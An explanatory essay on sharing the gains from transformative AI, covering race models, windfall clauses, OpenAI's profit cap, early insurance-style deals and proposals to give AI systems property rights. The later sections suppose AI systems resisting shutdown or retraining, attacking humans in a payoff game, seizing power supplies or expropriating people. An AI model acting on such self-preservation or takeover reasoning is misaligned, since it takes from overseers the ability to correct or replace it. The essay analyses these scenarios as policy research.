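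Several judges are better than one if they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, where merit and error varied equally, half of a researcher's lead was real when one judge scored her. If she instead gets the average score of 25 independent judges, about 96% of her lead is real. But if half of the variance in each judge's error comes from a bias they all share, such as being impressed by fame, the figure is only about 66%, and adding more judges will barely raise it. AI judges trained on similar data may share even more of their errors.

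A smaller prize makes cheating less attractive and draws less effort away from unmeasured work. It also weakens the reward for honest effort, though not by much for people with satiable preferences.

A lottery can reduce the incentive to cheat without reducing the prize. Suppose society has ten galaxies to give away, worth $10 million each. If it gives them to the ten highest-ranked people, moving from eleventh place to tenth is worth $10 million. If it draws ten winners at random from 1,000 people who meet a modest standard, meeting that standard is worth only $100,000 on average. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery of this kind for some research grants since 2013. However, someone who far exceeds the standard has no better chance than someone who just meets it.

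Equal shares require only a count of people, though someone who could copy herself could inflate that count. Society could divide 99.9% of resources equally and reserve 0.1% for rewards. Even if the judges got every reward wrong, they would misdirect only that 0.1%.

A mistake about an AI judge could do far more harm, because a misaligned AI with enough power could take everything, however small a share it was supposed to award. Giving the AI little authority would limit that harm, just as keeping a prize small limits the harm from awarding it wrongly. The AI could assess the evidence for each claim, while people made the awards and kept the ability to replace the AI.

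## How sharing the prize changes a race between developers

The losers of a race to build transformative AI could receive part of the winner's gains without anyone having to measure merit. Winning would then matter less, so developers would have less reason to be careless in order to win. Bostrom and colleagues expect a race to make developers invest less in safety research, resist delays for testing, and avoid control methods that need extra computing power or make an AI perform worse.

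Consider two developers. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, and the world survives with probability 0.9. A developer that cuts corners against a careful rival wins 80% of the time, but the world then survives with probability only 0.6. If the careful rival wins anyway, survival is still 0.9. The winner gets a share w of the gains and the loser gets 1 − w. A developer that cares only about its expected share compares two amounts:

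care: 0.9 × (0.5w + 0.5(1 − w)) = 0.45

haste: 0.8 × 0.6w + 0.2 × 0.9(1 − w) = 0.18 + 0.30w

A developer benefits from rushing only when the winner's share of the gains, w, exceeds 0.9. If the winner takes everything, a developer would cut the world's chance of survival from 90% to 66% to raise its own expected share from 0.45 to 0.48. Giving the loser slightly more than a tenth of the gains would be enough to remove the incentive to rush.

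That is true only if the rival is careful. If both cut corners, each has an even chance of winning, the chance of survival is 0.6, and each can expect 0.30. A developer that stays careful while its rival cuts corners can expect 0.48 − 0.30w, which is better than 0.30 only when w is below 0.6.

| Winner's share | Care against a careful rival | Haste against a careful rival | Care against a hasty rival | Haste against a hasty rival | Best choice |
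|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.30 | Haste |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.255 | 0.30 | Whatever the rival does |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | Care |

When the winner's share is between 60% and 90%, each developer does best to copy the other. Sharing then makes a careful race possible but doesn't guarantee one, because each developer also needs to believe that its rival is being careful.

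The effect of sharing also depends on how dangerous developers think haste is. If a developer wrongly believes that the chance of survival after a hasty win is 0.85, it expects a payoff of 0.18 + 0.50w from haste, where w is the winner's share. It will then cut corners against a careful rival whenever w exceeds 0.54. Developers who are overconfident about their own safety may therefore cut corners unless the prize is split almost equally.

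### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety.

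Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the two-developer example, if the winner gets 90%, the loser gets one ninth as much, so enmity is about 0.89. With an equal split, enmity is 0.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the danger in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

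s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

Safety can't exceed 1. Below that limit, halving enmity doubles safety, and doubling the number of teams halves it.

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's, s. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between teams. The leader can therefore choose any safety up to Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. If sharing the prize halved the enmity, the leader's safety would be 0.8.

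In the third case, each team knows only its own capability, and its safety is c / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the risk of disaster in all three cases when µ = 1.

| Teams | Capabilities that each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | Its own | 67% | 56% | 39% |
| Two | Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 10% |
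| Five | None | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Five | Its own | 83% | 72% | 40% |
| Five | Everyone's | 83% | 67% | 22% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row, but it helps least when teams know only their own capability. In that case, with two teams and an enmity of 0.1, all scores lie between 0 and about 0.09, so a team can overtake many possible rivals with a tiny cut in safety.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race is always safest when teams know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to take risks. More teams usually increase the danger, but they reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Sharing the prize would reduce the part of enmity that comes from money.

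### The Windfall Clause

The best-developed proposal for such sharing is a windfall clause, a developer's binding promise to give away part of any extremely large future profits from AI. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Windfall Clause* credits the idea to Nick Bostrom.

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggest treating annual profits as a windfall once they reach about 1% of world output. That would now be more than $1 trillion, which no company has ever earned in a year. A shorter paper with the same title, by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), gives an example of what a signatory might owe. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket.

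| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The small payments due on profits below 1% of world output would show that signatories intend to be bound and would test whether the clause works. At the top rate, companies keep half of every extra dollar of profit, so they still gain by earning more. A company with profits equal to half of world output would give away about 44% of them.

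O'Keefe and his co-authors consider a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, roughly a tenth of that profit. If the company had a 1% chance of reaching that level and then owed the same amount every year, they estimate that the expected cost today would be about $650 million, using a discount rate of roughly 10%. A rate of exactly 10% would give a figure closer to $1 billion. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave about $414 million in cash.

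The low expected cost matters legally because American directors must act in their company's interests. Courts give directors wide discretion over donations and judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him over $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay from a company worth about $100 million earlier that year, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them. *England & Wales & Windfalls* belongs to a series on whether the clause is legal in seven common-law jurisdictions. Its author shelved the series in 2023.

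Under the 2020 proposal, each signatory makes its contract with a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it for the common good. The main aims are to support people who lose their jobs to AI, limit inequality, reduce the risk of political upheaval and strengthen the norm that AI should benefit everyone. A tax could serve many of these aims, and O'Keefe and his co-authors concede that it might be better overall. But only individual companies have to consent to a clause, and its money could more easily cross borders.

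### When developers would join

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether the clause would also make a race safer. They added two quantities to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. One is τ, the share of the prize that the winner gives away. The other is donation enmity, written here as d, which measures how much less a developer values donated money than money it keeps after winning. At d = 0.2, donated money is worth 80% as much. If the winner's AI works, the payoffs are:

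winner: (1 − τ) + τ(1 − d)

loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)

The donated part is worth the same to the winner and the loser, so developers compete only for the part that the winner keeps. With an enmity of 0.5, a donation enmity of 0.2 and a pledge of half the prize, the winner's payoff falls from 1 to 0.9 and the loser's rises from 0.5 to 0.65. Losing is then about 28% worse than winning, instead of 50%. If the developers know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.1, its safety rises from 0.20 to 0.36. Its expected payoff rises from 0.20 to about 0.32, even though it gives away half the prize, because it is much more likely to survive.

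An early clause is one that developers sign before they know who is ahead. If they pledge the whole prize, they have nothing left to compete for, so they choose full safety. With two developers, µ = 2 and an enmity of 0.5, each expects a payoff of about 0.58 without a clause. Both are therefore better off pledging everything if they value the donated prize at more than 58% of a win.

With five developers, the race is more dangerous and each developer's expected payoff without a clause is only about 0.33. Each would gain from a full pledge even if it valued the donated prize at 40% of a win and a rival's victory at 50%. Bova and colleagues find the same pattern when they increase enmity or reduce the importance of skill. Developers therefore have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, but only if they recognise the danger.

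A late clause is one that developers sign after learning who is ahead. A leader far enough ahead to choose full safety without the clause would lose τ × d by joining. A less safe leader will join if d is no more than 1 / (1 + s), where s is its safety without the clause. For example, if s is 0.4 and d is 0.3, a pledge of about 68% makes the leader fully safe and doubles its expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.80. If d is 0.8 instead, the leader would not benefit from any pledge.

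A small pledge can be less attractive to the leader than a large one. When s is 0.4 and d is 0.6, a 30% pledge raises safety only to about 0.47 and lowers the leader's payoff to 0.38, while a 70% pledge raises safety to about 0.77 and the payoff to 0.45.

Developers who haven't signed would also benefit from the donations and the safer race, so each might prefer to let the others sign. Bova and his co-authors therefore suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined, but a single holdout could then block it. In the model, a leader that refuses because it is already safe does no harm, but a real developer might refuse because it wrongly believed itself safe. New competitors could also appear after the others had signed.

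### Who controls the donated money

The model assumes that all developers value the donations equally. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that they won't if the winner's managers decide where the money goes. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company would normally receive 10% of its profits. If the company donated half its profits and she chose the causes, she would receive 5% for herself and control another 50%. Someone with strong political views might find that a much better prize than the original 10%.

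A pledge to donate might also make losing worse for a rival executive. The winner could spend trillions of dollars on causes he dislikes, and any shares he owned in the winning company would pay him less. In Bova's terms, the winner might value the donated money as much as money it kept, while the loser valued it no more than any other success by a rival. Enmity would then stay the same however much the winner pledged.

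As a remedy, the post suggests that all companies name the same beneficiaries in advance, for example by promising an equal cash payment to every person. A commenter replies that the sample plans in the 2020 report already send the money to a trust that the developer doesn't control. The post's author answers that managers would still have a lot of freedom in setting up the trust. So before anyone knows who will win, a clause needs to settle who will choose the beneficiaries.

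### Racing by working faster

Developers can also make a race more dangerous without cutting their safety budgets, by advancing faster than safety researchers can learn. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that choose how much of their compute to use to make AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. A laboratory that reaches that level earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but any of the three can cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone's gains.

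A month's delay usually reduces the danger in this model, because safety researchers learn more before AI becomes more powerful. Each laboratory accepts another month only if it reduces the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning. π is the share of the industry's final value that the winner receives as a prize, and the laboratories divide the rest equally. With three laboratories and π at 50%, the required reduction in hazard is about 8.3 percentage points for each month of delay. Cutting π to 25% lowers it to 4.5 percentage points.

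The next table converts π into the winner's total share, which also includes its part of the equally divided remainder.

| Arrangement | Winner's total share | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize is 75% of the total | 83% | 95% | 81% |
| Prize is 50% of the total | 67% | 50% | 75% |
| Prize is 25% of the total | 50% | 8% | 49% |
| Laboratories divide everything equally | 33% | 0.33% | 12% |
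| One research limit chosen for all the laboratories' joint benefit | Any | 0.06% | 6% |

Equal division among three laboratories leaves twice as much risk as the common limit. If one laboratory causes a catastrophe, the other two lose their two thirds of the gains, so each laboratory still takes account of only a third of the danger its research adds.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project and chooses κ so that laboratories spend half their compute on research. With a starting risk of 25% instead, equal division lowers the risk to about 10%, and a common limit lowers it to about 4%. The model also leaves out customers and patients who might benefit from faster progress.

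It does show why most developers would have to take part. If only one laboratory slows to the common limit, its rivals cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. Requiring more safety work without reducing the prize also has a limited effect. When all laboratories must spend a quarter of their compute on safety, they raise capability research to 75%, and the risk is still about 54%. Gan therefore doubts that the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits, will slow the race.

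Laboratories could share discoveries instead of money. If each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead. In Gan's model, they would then slow to the same pace as under the common limit. In practice, laboratories might publish late or keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

Gan also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace. This is compatible with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that ignorance is safest. Teams in that paper's model choose their safety level once, whereas companies trying to keep to an agreed pace need to see whether their rivals are doing the same.

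### An experiment with a simplified race

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved in a similar race. The researchers recruited 338 participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, safe development moved a player forward by one step and unsafe development by one and a half. Unsafe development also brought a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and the player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's money. If the two were level, they split the prize.

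Each unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose all their earnings from the game. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would behave more safely in the 90% group than in the 60% group, but found no significant difference. People's willingness to take risks in a separate test didn't predict their choices in the game.

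In an analysis they hadn't planned, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. Players who were behind also seemed to choose it more often, though this result was statistically weaker and depended on what both players had done before. People who react this way could easily end up in the hasty equilibrium of the two-developer example when the winner's share is between 60% and 90%.

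The experiment doesn't test whether sharing the prize reduces risk-taking, because every group competed for the same prize under the same rules. Players' risky choices also endangered only their own earnings, while a catastrophe caused by AI would harm everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took more risks when more of the reward went to the winner. Those results support sharing, but the experiments rarely involved a repeated race in which risky choices also brought faster progress. A more direct test would keep the danger fixed and vary only the winner's share.

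### When sharing money is not enough

Developers may want more than money from winning. The first to build transformative AI may also gain lasting fame and control over how people use it. Suppose fame and control make up a fraction k of the prize's value and only the winner can have them. If the developers split the money equally, the winner still gets (1 + k)/2 of the total value. In the two-developer example, splitting the money equally makes care the best response to a hasty rival only if k is below 20%. If k is above 80%, each developer prefers haste even against a careful rival.

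Sharing also works less well on developers with linear preferences. Suppose the winner gets 95% of the gains and the loser 5%. Against a careful rival, a developer with linear preferences can expect 0.465 from haste and 0.45 from care, so it cuts corners. Now suppose a developer has satiable preferences, so that 5% of the gains would give it 95% of everything it wants and 95% would give it 99%. It can expect about 0.87 from care and only about 0.65 from haste, so the same 5% guarantee is enough to make it choose care.

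Fear of what a rival would do with its power is harder to reduce with money. If a developer believes that a rival's victory would bring a permanent dictatorship, the developer's enmity may be close to 1 even if the rival promises to share its profits generously. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. A joint project could help in such cases because it would give both sides some control over the AI.

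Sharing too much could also discourage useful work. Suppose careful development reduces each of the two developers' payoffs by 0.05, on the same scale as their expected shares. If they split the gains equally, a developer that keeps working can expect 0.45 − 0.05, or 0.40. If it stops and lets its careful rival win, it can expect 0.45. Having one fewer competitor might make the race safer, but if both stopped, there would be no AI and no gains to share. Bostrom and colleagues point out that delay could also be very bad for people now alive, some of whom might live much longer if superintelligence arrived in time to cure them.

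The winner's share must exceed about 56% to keep both developers working at that cost, and it must be below 60% to make care the best choice whatever the rival does. If development cost 0.10, the winner's share would have to exceed about 61% to keep both working, so no division could meet both conditions. Society could instead pay the guaranteed share only to developers who had done serious work, but it would then have to measure their effort.

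## Whether promises to share can bind

A losing developer, like anyone else promised part of the gains, will act as though the winner keeps everything unless it believes the winner will share the gains. OpenAI has provided the clearest test so far of how long such a promise lasts.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Any returns above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI said in its announcement that it needed billions of dollars for computers and staff. It expected that, if it succeeded, it would create far more value than it would owe investors and employees, and it wanted the nonprofit to use the rest to benefit humanity.

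In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would drop the cap. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. Investors also wanted the change. SoftBank had agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

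The new structure took effect in October 2025. Investors and employees now hold ordinary shares, with no cap on their value. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

Whether the public lost by this depends on how much OpenAI comes to be worth. Suppose the old limits would have let investors and employees take the first $1 trillion between them, a figure invented for illustration. The table leaves out the foundation's right to extra shares and any later dilution of its stake.

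| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

Removing the profit cap leaves the foundation better off if OpenAI becomes an ordinary giant company, but much worse off if OpenAI captures a large part of the world economy, which is the case the cap was meant for. In 2019, the cap cost investors little because the profits it limited were distant. By 2025 those profits looked closer, and OpenAI had already gained whatever trust and staff the cap was going to bring it. Time inconsistency would predict that a promise would be abandoned at about that point, though the company's need for money would also explain the change.

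The nonprofit's control of OpenAI did survive from the old arrangement. In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed a structure that would end that control, but it decided to keep the nonprofit in charge after discussing the plan with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can enforce the duties of charities. The foundation still appoints the company's directors. But the attorneys general did not insist on keeping the cap, and the rest of humanity, which was supposed to receive the excess, had no contract under which it could sue.

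### Shares instead of a promise

People who already own part of an AI company don't have to rely on its generosity. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide buy their shares. In his fullest example, one American company sells shares to anyone, including citizens of rival countries, up to a limit such as 20% for any one country. Some shares carry one vote and others 10 or 1,000, so the company can spread its profits more widely than control over its decisions.

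The host government would still regulate the company and could stop it from releasing dangerous products, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. This promise could also be broken, so Bostrom suggests several ways to deter the government from breaking it. The company could keep some of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them in retaliation. A group of countries could also hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signals that keep the American data centres running. If enough of them stopped, the data centres would shut down.

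He relies even more on the owners. If politicians, pension funds and rich families in many countries hold shares, they all have a reason to oppose confiscation. Mining companies use the same tactic when they invite prominent local families to invest in a mine, because a government is less likely to cheat its own elite than to cheat foreigners.

Wide shareholding would still be very unequal. Bostrom estimates that share ownership worldwide has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92. He compares this with a nationalised American project that benefits all Americans equally and nobody else, which would have a coefficient of about 0.96 because Americans are only 4.2% of the world's people.

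The result of this comparison depends on assuming that foreigners would get nothing. If the American project gave just 10% of its gains to the other 95.8% of humanity, in equal amounts, its coefficient would fall to about 0.86, and it would be the more equal of the two. But foreigners would then depend on an American promise to keep paying, and selling them shares is meant to avoid that dependence.

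People too poor to invest would be left out. If the company were worth $10 trillion, one person's equal share would cost about $1,200, which is more than a year's income for someone living on $3 a day. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for such people. He also expects ordinary taxes on profits and dividends to spread the gains further. But the protections he wants against confiscation could make it harder to raise those taxes later, since shareholders would call a steep tax a form of confiscation, and the countries with the keys might agree.

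He considers the objection that none of this is necessary because a single generous owner could make everyone rich. He replies that this prospect may seem too unreal to calm anyone before the transition, whereas people can watch the value of their shares rise. A rival government that owns part of the leading company may therefore feel less need to race or to sabotage it. He expects only a modest effect, because a rival would still fear that the United States might refuse to sell it the most capable systems.

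### What governments and companies have committed

The firmest commitments of 2025 and 2026 are small compared with the sums in these proposals. When OpenAI restructured, its foundation committed $25 billion, initially for health research and for protecting society from the risks of AI. The foundation's directors choose the recipients, and no individual has a claim to any of the money.

A US law passed in July 2025 comes closer to giving people capital of their own. The government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track American share prices, and the child can't withdraw it before the year they turn 18. If share prices rose a thousandfold, each account would hold $1 million. Because the accounts belong to named people, a later government would find it harder to take them back than to cancel a yearly payment. But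 the law gives nothing to adults or to children in other countries, and Congress did not pass it to share the gains from AI.

In August 2025 the American government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Any profit will go to the Treasury, and the government has not promised to pass it on to citizens. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in growth from AI, but it did not say how much AI companies would contribute.

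### Deals that are possible only beforehand

Rivals may agree to share while neither knows who will win. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of ending up with everything, and each values a share of the resources at the square root of that share. Having all the resources is then worth 1 and having none is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 to each country. An equal split is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, so both prefer it. Once one country has won, splitting the resources would reduce its value from 1 to about 0.71, so it would no longer agree to share.

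Forethought argued in March 2026 that people should therefore make some deals before the transition, even though it is usually wise to put off decisions that are hard to reverse. The argument resembles the one for buying insurance before a loss, since nobody will insure a house that is already on fire.

The range of acceptable deals shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer. If a country values its share of the gains at the square root of that share, and has a chance p of winning, it will accept any share above p².

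| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the rival accepts | Left for them to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

Waiting reduces the amount left to bargain over on average, even though the odds may become closer. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance today, which leaves 32% to bargain over. A year from now its chance will be either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. The amount left will then be 42% or 18%, an average of 30%. Forethought proves that some loss of this kind always occurs in its model, as long as both sides interpret new evidence sensibly. The leader might still want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it enough to make an early deal worthwhile.

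In Forethought's model, the value each country places on its resources grows with their logarithm. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. At even odds, each country would accept any guaranteed amount above 100 units, and both would accept an equal split until the leader's chance of winning passed about 92%. If value grew with the square root of resources instead, they would stop agreeing to an equal split at about 71%. If value were proportional to resources, they would gain nothing from insuring against a loss.

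The model also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each country in the square-root example believed it had an 80% chance, each would demand at least 64%, and no division could satisfy both. Rivals who are confident in their own laboratories may well be in this position.

Individuals could make similar deals that depend on how much there will be to share. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob each expect to have 100 units if space resources become available and 10 if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob mostly wants to avoid ending up with very little. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if the resources become available, and she agrees to pay him 8 if they don't. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. Bob ends up with either 70 or 18, which he prefers to the original 100 or 10.

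People could even make trades that depend on the answers to moral questions. Suppose Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is right, in which case resources could do 100 times as much good. Ben doesn't care about the theory. They have 50 units each, and he promises her all of his if the theory proves right, in return for 6 of hers if it doesn't. The good Ava can expect to do nearly doubles, and the number of units Ben can expect to have rises from 50 to 50.4. They would need a judge they both trusted to decide whether the theory was right, and Forethought hopes AI could do this.

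### Holding a winner to the deal

A country that is about to win everything has little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation. Forethought discusses several ways to stop it from taking the prize:

- The two countries could grow in step, so that neither ever becomes strong enough to defeat the other and each can retaliate against small violations. This requires each to see what the other is building, and it fails if one can develop a decisive technology in secret.
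- They could make agreements for limited periods, as the signatories of the Antarctic Treaty did when they allowed for a review after 30 years. But a country that expects to renegotiate soon has a reason to race for a stronger position first.
- Each could put AI systems in charge of some of its own forces, with instructions to punish any breach, including a breach by its own government. The other country would have to be able to inspect those systems.
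- They could build a joint force under the control of AI systems, or merge so many of their institutions that neither could easily act alone.

These methods depend on untested technology, and governments would have to trust it with their survival. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of them would work, but unsure.

A smaller promise would be easier to keep. In the square-root example, suppose the countries agree only that the loser will get 10%. Before the result, this is worth 0.5 × √0.9 + 0.5 × √0.1, or about 0.63, to each of them, so it brings almost two thirds of the benefit of an equal split. The winner would be much less tempted to cheat, because breaking its promise would raise its value from about 0.95 to 1, rather than from 0.71 to 1 with an equal split. Even a moderate penalty might deter it.

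### The danger of deciding too early

An early deal could bind people to choices they made before they understood them. Bob may realise later that he could have used his 30 units for something he cares about deeply. This differs from the ordinary regret of someone who buys insurance and never needs it, because Bob's reasoning was poor from the start. If people can no longer earn money by working, he may never recover from the mistake. For similar reasons, societies don't let children sign long contracts or take on debt, and adults may understand the resources of space no better than a child understands a mortgage.

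Rich and well-connected people could buy up claims cheaply from everyone else, as happened with Russia's privatization vouchers. Governments that made early deals would also commit citizens who had no say in them, including people not yet born.

Forethought suggests some safeguards. Only people who can show that they understand a deal might be allowed to make it, and nobody might be allowed to stake more than, say, 10% of their future resources. The parties could also agree to let a later AI system cancel the deal if it finds that one of them badly misjudged the terms.

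The last safeguard could defeat the deal's purpose. Whoever ends up worse off under the deal will want to show that it was foolish, and a country that has just won everything will be in a good position to choose the AI system that decides. A limit on the size of the stake avoids this problem and fits the earlier calculation, in which guaranteeing the loser a tenth brought most of the benefit. The case for early deals is therefore strongest for modest guarantees between great powers, and weakest for individuals who would sign away most of what they might one day own.

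### Why people might promise AI systems a share

AI systems might be among the parties that share the gains. An AI that pursues its own aims could resist being shut down or retrained, and its developers might offer it something in return for not resisting.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model this as a game between humans and AI systems that are powerful but not certain to win a fight. Humans could attack by deleting the systems or giving them new goals. The payoffs measure how far each side achieves what it wants.

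| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. The threat of legal punishment doesn't help, because AIs that already expect deletion have nothing more to lose.

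If humans gave AIs a right not to be deleted, the AIs would have reason to expect humans to take it away, because every improvement for the AIs comes at humans' expense. Humans could still make the AIs work for them, and the AIs would get part of what humans would have gained by destroying them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans get 3,500 and the AIs 1,500, which is more than the AIs would get from a war. But the AIs need more than 1,000 to keep the peace, and humans will respect the right only if they keep more than 3,000, so there wouldn't be enough for both if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000.

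A contract not to attack would fail too, because after a successful attack there might be no court and nobody left to bring a claim. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights that companies already have: to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computer time to pursue its own aims. A court can enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides gain from it. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades bring each side 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would bring.

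Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience, which matters more than they suggest. If each trade counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 300. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, each side must discount by less than 0.06% per trade. An AI that trades every day could meet that limit while discounting the future by up to about 20% a year, but one that trades once a year would need almost perfect patience.

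Mutual attack also remains a possible outcome under trade. An AI that expects humans to attack gets 1,000 by attacking as well and nothing by offering a vaccine. Rights can make peace the better choice for both sides, but only if each believes the other will choose it too. The AI also faces this choice again every day. If it grows stronger and an attack becomes worth 50,000, only future trades, not past profits, give it a reason to hold back.

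Salib and Goldstein point to evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who received a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. These cases are encouraging, but they involve people who needed similar things and could hurt one another. Britain and Germany also went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners.

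### Whether AIs would still want to trade

The argument requires people to have something to sell. They could sell land and other resources at first, but once the AIs had bought what they wanted, the argument would hold only if human work remained valuable.

Human labor might remain valuable even if AIs were better at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work, so she pays an accountant $300 to do them in an hour. An AI whose goal was to find as many prime numbers as possible might likewise pay people to maintain its computers so that it could use all its chips for mathematics.

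This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring people. An AI short of energy would be better off doing the work itself, because people need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein concede that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

### Whether AIs would protect everyone's property

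Guive Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. He thinks property could protect people even if their work were worthless. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 states don't take Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion. They could change the constitution, and they would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would then fear being next and invest less, and that the loss would far exceed what the 49 states had taken.

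He argues that if AIs owned property, they would have the same reason to leave human property alone. Even an AI that only wanted paperclips might prefer to work and invest so that it could buy them, since a revolution could fail. AIs without rights would share a grievance that gave them an obvious reason to unite.

In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan objects that AIs could distinguish those who produce something from those who don't, and take everything from humans without giving productive AIs a reason to feel threatened. Assadi replies that AIs will also become obsolete as newer ones appear, so an AI that expects to live on its savings one day would not want a rule that allows the unproductive to be robbed. But if owners can keep upgrading their AIs, or the AIs can upgrade themselves, the AIs may never expect to need that protection. Assadi asks why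 people couldn't be upgraded too, and Filan answers that an AI's workings are much easier to inspect and change than a brain's.

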